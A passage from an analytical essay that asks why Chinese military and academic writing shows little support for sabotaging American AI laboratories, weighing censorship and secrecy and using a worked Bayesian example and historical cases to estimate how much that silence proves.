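Many Chinese writers may not expect AGI to arrive suddenly. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, writes in the Tsinghua collection that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. In Lu's account, the United States concentrates resources on breakthroughs in the most advanced models, while China spreads AI through industry and government and doesn't commit to one technical route. An official who thinks of AI as infrastructure would worry about adopting it too slowly, not about an American laboratory suddenly gaining a decisive lead.

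Western researchers disagree about how far Beijing shares this outlook, partly because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". One analyst concluded that AGI had become central to China's strategy, while others found little sign of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who saw little evidence of a Chinese government push for AGI, conceded that he couldn't see into the defence sector. Rong and Hu avoid the ambiguity in the Chinese term by using the English abbreviation "AGI" for most of their article, so at least some people at the PLA's top university have thought about AGI in the stronger sense.

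Confidence in catching up would also make sabotage less attractive. Su Ruolin and Jia's argument about blockades reflects such confidence, and DeepSeek's founder has said AGI is the company's goal. But in January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, acknowledged that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. An official who took that gap seriously might find sabotage more tempting.

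China has less risky options than attacking American territory, including more warheads, decoys and faster warning. Ge Hanwen, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wants a stronger nuclear force. In Morris and Gao's summary, he argues that real nuclear stability can come only from mutually assured destruction. More missiles would help against many American technologies at once, while destroying a data centre would only delay one.

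The risk of retaliation is a further deterrent. China has data centres of its own, and a country that is behind in AI would have fewer to spare if each side sabotaged the other's. A physical attack on American soil could start the war between nuclear powers that it was supposed to prevent. Cai Cuihong, who with Dai Liting earlier argued that enough weapons would survive a first strike, describes US-Chinese rivalry over AI as "symbiotic competition". She thinks linked supply chains, shared dangers and contacts between researchers make pure confrontation unlikely. Her argument is weaker for a covert attack that the victim might never trace.

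These explanations assume that the authors would write about sabotage if they favoured it, but censorship could stop them. Chinese rules that took effect on 1 March 2025 limit what people may publish online about the PLA, and Morris and Gao expect the rules to curb images, maps and reports of troop movements. A theoretical article about American data centres wouldn't obviously break them, but an editor might still refuse it because a call to attack the United States would embarrass the Chinese government, which says it wants dialogue on AI.

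The people closest to any real plan for sabotage have a stronger reason to keep quiet, because sabotage works best when the victim doesn't expect it. A Chinese officer who had found a way into an American laboratory's network, for example, would ruin the operation by publishing an article about it.

### How much does the silence prove?

Finding no published support for preventive action would say very little about a government's secret intentions. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a government is inclined to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Suppose also that a government with this inclination would leave a published trace of it 20% of the time, and that one without it would leave something similar 2% of the time, perhaps because of an eccentric author. Finding no trace would then lower the probability only from 10% to about 8%.

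Out of 1,000 such governments, 100 would be inclined to sabotage, and 80 of those would leave no trace. Of the other 900, 882 would leave no trace. Finding no trace therefore lowers the probability that a government is inclined to sabotage only from 10% to about 8% (80 out of 962).

Finding a text proposing preventive action would change the estimate much more than finding none. The text would come from one of 38 governments, 20 of them inclined to sabotage, so the probability that its government is so inclined would rise to about 53%. A proposal from the Academy of Military Science would be much stronger evidence than one from a provincial lecturer. If writers without official backing produced such texts 15% of the time, finding one would raise the probability only to about 13%.

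The search might also have missed some texts, so the second row of the table is for a search that finds only half of those that exist. The last row is for a government that relies on open threats, as predicted in the American thesis, assuming it would publish them 90% of the time.

| Suspicion, starting at 10% | Trace found if true | Trace found if false | Suspicion after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
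| Secretly inclined to sabotage | 20% | 2% | about 8% |
| The same, but the search misses half the texts | 10% | 1% | about 9% |
| Relies on open threats of sabotage | 90% | 2% | about 1% |

Silence is thus much better evidence against open threats than against secret plans. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a system of deterrence, which works only if the other side knows about the threat. If Beijing were already trying to restrain American AI companies this way, it would have to tell someone. But it could do so privately, through diplomats or intelligence services, so even the 1% in the table is probably too low.

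In 1963 and 1964 American officials secretly discussed attacking Chinese nuclear sites before China could test a bomb, and historians learned most of what they know about this from documents released decades later. The Soviet Union, by contrast, let the idea of a strike circulate abroad in 1969 because it wanted Beijing to be afraid. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on those sites, and a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB raised the possibility in a London newspaper. A similar Chinese threat against American AI today might be easier to find in diplomatic contacts and the foreign press than in Chinese military journals.
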